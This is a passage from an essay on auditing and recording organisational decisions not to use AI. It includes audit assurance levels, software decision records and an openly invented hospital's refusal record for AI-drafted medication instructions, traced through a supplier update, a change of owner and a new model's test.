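| 3, high | Several years | Possibly several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
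| 4, very high | Continuous | Possibly several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At level 1, auditors would largely take the company's word, so they could add little to an announcement that it had withheld a model. At level 2, they would read records of decisions, interview staff in several departments and see how the company had allocated its computing power. They could probably confirm when the decision to withhold the model was made, who made it and whether the company followed its own procedure. But they would still assume that the company was not actively deceiving them.

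An audit would need to reach level 3 or 4 to support a claim that nobody has used the model since. At those levels, auditors would try to find undisclosed activity by accounting for the company's computing power, much as financial auditors account for cash. This works best for large training runs. A dozen engineers using a finished model would need far less computing power, and Brundage and colleagues expect only level 4 to detect small hidden jobs. In January 2026, they judged level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible, but thought that with heavy investment level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027.

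Companies' main objection is confidentiality, and it is a serious one. An auditor with access to a model or its safety tests could leak trade secrets or help attackers. Brundage and colleagues suggest supervised devices, work on the company's premises and separate teams that each see only part of the material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an evaluator and a company work together without either exposing its secrets, but only on small systems not in commercial use. The public would usually get a shortened report and have to trust the auditor about the rest. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it, as financial auditors do.

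Staff have a claim to privacy. A police department could come closer to proving that nobody used AI if it recorded everything officers did on their computers, but few people would accept that much monitoring to enforce a rule about report writing. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, warn that indiscriminate recording raises concerns about surveillance and that too much information can hide what matters. They also point out that incomplete records can mislead investigators about where a problem lies.

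Most of this is too expensive for ordinary organisations. A company that trains the most advanced models can easily spend half a million dollars, but no police department would spend that much to check one declined use. A department could more realistically commission limited assurance on a narrow claim, though people may read the result as covering a broader one.

When HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis, it also publicised an outside audit as showing that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. The audit covered only one kind of assessment, for people early in their careers, so it was poor evidence about the rest of HireVue's products.

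Auditors can also run the wrong test without noticing. ACCA, an accountancy body that reviews its members' work, says auditors of sales commonly take their samples from the accounts when they should start from original documents such as orders or till rolls. Such a test can look thorough but has almost no chance of finding an unrecorded sale. Auditors of AI use will probably make the same mistake by sampling from the usage log, because it is the easiest record to get.

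Brundage and colleagues worry that AI audits could become a box-ticking exercise, particularly while companies choose and pay their own auditors. They propose an independent body that would inspect auditors and could revoke their accreditation. That would help with auditors who are careless or too willing to please the company, but even an honest auditor could not find AI use that left no record.

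## A record that can be checked and kept up to date

An auditor can check a decision not to use AI only if somebody wrote down what it covered. Clark's memo to King County's police chiefs did this better than most, but it had no owner, no procedure for exceptions and no review date. A fuller record would include all three and still be short enough for busy people to write and read. Nobody has trialled the eleven-field design proposed here, and the evidence for its parts comes mostly from other kinds of decisions.

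### What software teams write down

Programmers also inherit decisions that nobody can explain. In *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), Michael Nygard of the software company Cognitect proposed that teams write an architecture decision record, a text file of one or two pages, for each important choice about how to build a system. He described a newcomer who finds an old decision without the reasons for it. She can blindly accept it, which may mean following a rule that no longer makes sense, or blindly reverse it, which may break something the rule protected. Anyone who takes over an unexplained decision not to use AI has the same two bad options.

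Nygard's format has a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences, including the bad ones. Teams number the records and never reuse a number. When they reverse a decision, they keep the old record, mark it "superseded" and link it to the new one.

The evidence for these records is mostly that people like them. Nygard had used them for about three months when he published the idea, and the six to ten developers who had rotated through the projects all said they appreciated the context. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) attributes their popularity to how easily teams can adopt them, but finds them less suited to complex decisions. According to *Lore* (2026), they also routinely go out of date because teams keep them in separate files and have to update them by hand as the code changes.

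Unlike a software team, which can revisit its own choices at any time, a hospital makes decisions that bind people who had no part in them. Brandes (2026) points out in *Record Sufficiency* that architecture decision records have no place for the authority behind a decision, the scope of the result or a way to challenge it. Brandes lists ten questions that the record of a contested decision should answer, including "What must stay true for the status to hold?"

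### The record, field by field

In early 2025, Eastmere, an invented hospital, tested a language model that drafts instructions on which medicines patients should take at home, then decided not to use it. Real hospitals make similar decisions. *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features* (Diaz, 2026) reports on one in Savannah, Georgia, that plans to introduce AI features gradually, with clinical oversight.

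Eastmere gives its record a number (14), a date (10 March 2025) and a status ("in force"). It could also publish a hash of the file so it can later prove that nobody has rewritten the reasons.

| Field | Eastmere's entry | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task, described by function | Using generative AI, in any product, to write or reword instructions on which medicines a patient should take, change or stop after leaving hospital. This includes asking someone else to do it. | A renamed product escapes the refusal |
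| Decision-maker and authority | Helen Marsh, chief medical officer, under the clinical software policy | Staff treat the refusal as advice, and nobody knows who can reverse it |
| Evidence and model version | Product, version, settings and test date. Serious errors in 27 of 300 AI drafts and 6 of 300 staff-written instructions. | People apply the results to a different model |
| Reasons that can expire | Too many serious errors; the software cannot read the medication list that pharmacists have checked | The refusal outlives its reasons |
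| Reasons that do not expire | A clinician must read, and answer for, every instruction before the patient gets it | A good test score overrides an objection that was never about accuracy |
| What staff do instead | Doctors fill in a template; a pharmacist checks it for patients on five or more medicines | Staff under pressure turn to a chatbot |
| Built-in barrier, and how to test it | IT switches off the feature and tries to use it from an ordinary doctor's account after every update | The refusal depends on memory |
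| Exceptions | Only the chief medical officer can grant one, in writing, for up to 30 days | Informal favours become normal practice |
| Owner | Owen Pryce, lead pharmacist; if he leaves, the chair of the medicines safety committee | Nobody notices that something has changed |
| Review triggers | Every 10 March; any update that adds text generation; a model with at most 6 serious errors in 600 new drafts | The refusal lapses, or continues, through neglect |
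| Who may read it | Staff and auditors: everything except legal advice. Public: the task, the main reasons, the next review date and how to ask for an earlier one. | Staff break a rule they have never seen |

The field describing the task is probably the hardest to write. If Eastmere named only the product it had tested, the refusal might not cover a renamed successor, as could have happened with PredPol. If it refused "AI in discharge letters", it would also ban spell checkers and appointment reminders. Describing what the text does for the patient avoids both problems, though staff will still have to argue over some cases, such as machine translation of a doctor's written instructions.

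The evidence field has to be specific because models differ widely. In the blinded study *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, 62 health professionals took part in testing medication instructions from three systems. The median overall score was 88.4 for ChatGPT-4.0 and 66.5 for a small version of Meta's Llama. The same Llama model scored 79.9 when it could consult patient information leaflets, although that improvement could have been due to chance. If a hospital wrote only "we tested an AI and it failed", its record would not show which of these systems it had ruled out.

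Eastmere also has to define a serious error. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* describes a patient whose doctor had changed six medicines. One model's instructions mentioned none of them. Another model's draft included the new heart drug, metoprolol, and two blood thinners, but left out the instruction to stop atenolol, which metoprolol replaced. The two drugs work similarly, and taking both could dangerously slow the patient's heartbeat. The draft would have read well even without that instruction, so Eastmere counts a missing instruction to stop a medicine as a serious error.

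Keeping the two kinds of reason apart matters most when the technology improves. Better software could remove Eastmere's objections about errors and the medication list, but not its objection to instructions that no clinician has read, because that objection is about who is responsible for the instructions. A later chief medical officer could still drop the requirement that a clinician read them, but she would have to do so openly and under her own name. Similarly, one of Amodei's two objections to the Pentagon's terms rests on reliability and the other on principle.

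The field for what staff do instead of using AI is easy to overlook. Reviewers who admitted questionable use of AI at ICML often blamed their workload. If Eastmere refuses the software and gives doctors no other help with a slow task, some will probably find help elsewhere.

The hospital can handle exceptions the way King County's charging standards do, by requiring a senior colleague's approval and written reasons. If Marsh grants the same exception several times, she should probably revise the rule.

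### Building the refusal into the software

*When Should Algorithms Resign?* (Bhatt and Sargeant, 2024) proposes "algorithmic resignation", in which an organisation deliberately limits an AI system's help and leaves some decisions to people alone. The organisation builds the limit into the system rather than relying on punishing misuse. It sets the criteria in advance, based on how well the system handles a type of case, how expert the user is, and what the law or professional rules require. A law firm, for example, might allow ChatGPT for internal research but not for dealing with clients. The software could withhold its answer or show it with a warning.

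The paper argues for this idea without testing it, and some of the criteria would suit Eastmere badly. A system can hold back doubtful answers only if its confidence matches its accuracy, and a draft that omits a medicine may show no sign of doubt. Bhatt and Sargeant acknowledge that denying the system to certain staff can raise problems of unequal treatment. They suggest nudges, such as warnings, where a block would be too strong, but a tired doctor can easily click past a warning. Eastmere therefore blocks the feature for everyone. The medical trials suggest that such barriers can work well while in place, but this one covers only software the hospital controls.

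### Review dates and sunset clauses

Legislatures sometimes add a sunset clause to a law, which ends it on a fixed date unless they renew it. California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras took effect in 2020. It expired at the start of 2023 because legislators had not renewed it, and nobody had to show that the technology had become safer.

A sunset clause would be risky for Eastmere's refusal. If Pryce were ill in March, the hospital could end up allowing AI instructions without having looked at any new evidence. The refusal should therefore stay in force when someone misses a review. Busy people might then postpone the review for years, so two other rules are needed: the hospital's board hears about every missed review, and any doctor, nurse or patient representative can demand a review within 30 days.

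A sunset clause may be the better choice for a task where mistakes have minor consequences. If Eastmere had banned AI summaries of staff meetings, letting the ban expire after a year would do little harm, and managers would not have to review it.

A review date alone is also too slow for a technology that changes every few months, so Eastmere adds events that reopen the decision. It based the limit of 6 serious errors in 600 drafts on its own staff, who made serious errors in 2% of the instructions tested. With 6 errors, the 95% upper limit on the model's error rate is just under 2%, and with 7 it would be about 2.2%. Setting the number in advance makes it harder for enthusiasts to lower the standard after seeing the results, or for sceptics to raise it.

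### How a developer's record would differ

A developer's record has to describe a capability, rather than a task in the developer's own work, and state whether the refusal covers later models and customised versions. Otherwise readers could confuse the refusal with decisions about later models, as with Claude Mythos Preview. The evidence field would include the safeguards in place during the test, since removing them can change what a model does.

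A developer can restrict access to the model, train it to refuse certain requests and block accounts, while Eastmere can only change settings that its supplier provides. Eastmere's contract should therefore require notice of new AI features and a way to turn them off.

The exceptions field matters more in a developer's record than in a hospital's, because it would list the partners, government customers and employees who can still use a withheld model. The developer would replace the "what staff do instead" field with one stating what it offers customers who wanted the capability. The record's owner would need enough authority to stop a launch, which is more than a lead pharmacist needs to switch off a button.

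### A supplier adds the feature in an update

In September 2025, Eastmere's supplier installs a routine update. It includes Discharge Companion, which drafts the whole discharge letter, including the medicines, and is on by default. City officials told Kawakami and colleagues that AI features often reached them this way.

Nobody at Eastmere has heard of Discharge Companion, so a search for its name finds no refusal. But IT staff test the software from an ordinary doctor's account after every update, and this time they see a new drafting button. Record 14 covers the task under any product name, so IT staff switch off the medication section that afternoon. Pryce checks the software's log and finds that doctors have already used it for 14 patients. Pharmacists check those instructions and phone the patients whose instructions were wrong.

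The update also triggers a review, so Pryce asks the supplier what has changed. The supplier sends ratings from doctors who found the drafts clear and complete, but such ratings can't settle the matter. *Large Language Model–Assisted Discharge Instructions for Diabetic Kidney Disease* acknowledges that its expert raters were not blinded and could probably recognise the AI-assisted documents by their format, and that it did not measure whether patients understood the instructions or took their medicines. The supplier has no count of serious errors, and its software still cannot read the pharmacists' list. Although the feature has a new name, all the original reasons for refusing it still apply, so Eastmere keeps the refusal.

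If the supplier had provided no way to switch off the medication section, Eastmere would have had to give up the whole product or rely on telling staff not to use that section. It could have checked the usage log every week and demanded an off switch when it renewed the contract, but until then the refusal would have been much weaker.

### The owner leaves

Pryce takes a job elsewhere in June 2026. *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context* (Broekema, 2025) defines organisational forgetting as the unintended loss of knowledge or practices that an organisation once had. One cause is staff turnover, and another is that people remember a rule but forget why it exists. The second would leave Pryce's successor in the position of Nygard's newcomer.

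Broekema expects the risk to be lowest when one unit learns, stores and applies a lesson, and higher when different units do these jobs. Eastmere is at the high-risk end because pharmacists ran the test, the chief medical officer's staff keep the record, and IT controls the switch. Broekema offers this as theory and has not measured the risks. Much of the research on the subject is at a similar stage. For example, *The Dynamics of Organizational Forgetting* (Martin de Holan and Phillips, 2004) bases its theory on exploratory case studies of international business alliances.

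This work suggests using retrieval cues, which are signs or forms that remind people of knowledge when they need it. Eastmere puts a note beside the software setting that reads "Off under record 14. Ask the medicines safety committee before changing." An administrator who has never heard of Pryce will see the note when he is about to turn the feature on. *Lore* takes a similar approach to programming by storing the reasons for a change with the change itself.

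Pryce cannot complete the hospital's leaving checklist until someone takes over the record. Under the record's terms, that person is the chair of the medicines safety committee. She reads the reasons for the refusal, tries the blocked feature herself and signs. The refusal stays in force because Pryce's departure is not evidence about the software.

*Managing Organizational Forgetting* distinguishes accidental forgetting from intentional forgetting, which can help an organisation get rid of harmful knowledge. If the new owner thinks record 14 is out of date, she should ask for a review rather than let people forget it.

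### A new model passes the test

In November 2026, the supplier offers a new model. Eastmere's pharmacists test it on 600 recent discharges that the supplier has never seen, and have staff write instructions for the same patients. They find serious errors in 3 of the AI drafts and 11 of the staff-written ones. The upper limit on the model's error rate is about 1.3%, well within the hospital's standard. The new software also reads the pharmacists' checked medication list.

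These invented results match the trend in the research. Rehman, Jarrett and colleagues (2026), in *An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department*, report that up to 18% of discharge materials from earlier models contained potentially harmful inaccuracies. Newer models have reduced the risk, partly because they are more closely linked to structured patient records. Rehman and colleagues still advise against full automation and recommend that a clinician review and edit every draft.

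The two reasons that could expire no longer apply, so Eastmere should reverse most of its refusal. Marsh signs record 31, which lets the model draft medication instructions if a doctor or pharmacist reads, corrects and signs each one. The hospital still refuses to send drafts to patients automatically, because its objection to instructions no clinician has read still applies. It marks record 14 "superseded" and keeps it.

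Bhatt and Sargeant warn that even partial automation can make people complacent. A doctor who has seen 200 good drafts may barely read the next one before signing it, so Eastmere has pharmacists recheck a random sample of signed instructions every month. Record 31 has its own triggers for review, including any change of model.

If the facts had been slightly different, the hospital should have kept the refusal. The supplier might have run the test at a hospital whose patients took fewer medicines, or on cases it had already used to adjust the model. The model might have made few errors in a test where staff typed in the checked list by hand, while the product on sale still could not read it. Or the supplier might have offered only a version that sent instructions straight to patients, which the hospital should have refused even if the model had scored perfectly.

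### Would anyone read it?

The strongest reason to doubt this design is that organisations already fill in many forms badly. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must give reasons when they restrict a user's content. Brandes examined 25 published statements from 25 platforms. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item broke the rule, though that count is open to argument because a language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Brandes's own earlier format for decision records also failed to force people to give answers, since a software check accepted a record in which all 19 of the fields that answered the ten questions were blank.

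People also manipulate records. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners who worked with algorithmic systems. Of these, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisations, and 50 of the 58 called the changes positive. But 23 respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping, and one described colleagues changing information in bulk to meet their targets, then changing it back after an audit. Brandes acknowledges that no check on the record alone can catch a convincing lie, so an auditor at Eastmere would need to compare the record with the supplier's usage log and the pharmacists' original test files.

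Staff are more likely to see the record if Eastmere connects it to work they have to do anyway. IT staff see its number beside the setting, and a manager who wants to buy discharge software has to search the refusals before the finance office will approve the purchase. *Architecture Decision Record*, on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, recommends keeping records of software decisions to about a page, and the hospital should do the same. It should write a record only when other people will rely on the decision, because hundreds of records about trivial tools would make the few that matter hard to find.

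These measures may not be enough. A hospital could easily check by asking its newest doctors whether they may use AI for medication instructions and whom they would ask for an exception. If they didn't know, the record would be failing, however well Marsh had filled it in.

### Lawsuits and dangerous details

A lawyer for an injured patient could use record 14, which shows that Eastmere knew its own staff made serious errors in 2% of medication instructions. A hospital that knew this and did nothing would be hard to defend. Leaving the figure out would reduce the legal risk, but then nobody could judge whether a new model was better than the staff. Eastmere should keep the figure and act on it, for example by having pharmacists check more instructions. It can keep its lawyers' advice, which courts in many countries protect, in a separate file, but it should assume that a court could see the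 test results.

Written reasons can also help in court. Brandes explains that American courts judge a government agency's action on the reasons the agency gave at the time, and are suspicious of reasons it supplies later. That rule does not cover a private hospital, but a judge might still find a reason the hospital recorded when it made the decision more convincing than one it first offered after a patient sued.

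Disclosure is a bigger problem for developers. A company that explains exactly why it withheld a model may tell attackers which abilities to look for in other models. It could publish the decision, its scope and the review conditions, and show the test results only to an independent auditor. If the capability were new, even that might reveal too much, and delaying publication would be reasonable.

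A shorter public version can also omit information that outsiders need. None of the 25 statements that Brandes read included instructions for challenging the decision, although the law requires platforms to include them in the notice they send to the affected user. Eastmere's public summary therefore includes instructions for requesting a review.

### Refusals that last too long

A decision not to use AI can also harm patients. In *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension*, people acting as patients recalled 66.9% of the key points about medication after reading letters written by GPT-4, compared with 50.8% after standard hospital letters. Real patients may do worse, since they are ill and often worried, and the study does not show that they would take their medicines correctly. But if the gain is even half as large in practice, a hospital that kept an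 outdated ban on such letters for two years would leave many people less sure of what to take.

The record could make this worse, because a signed page with a number looks official and a cautious manager may find it easier to renew the refusal every March than to pay for another test. Eastmere's rules allow that unless somebody demands a review, and patients will rarely know to demand one because they won't know that they could have had clearer instructions. At each yearly review, the owner should therefore have to report what patients and staff are losing because of the refusal, as well as whether people are complying with it. If the hospital has not tested a current model for two years, the chief medical officer should have to pay for a test or explain in the record why she thinks the old result still applies.
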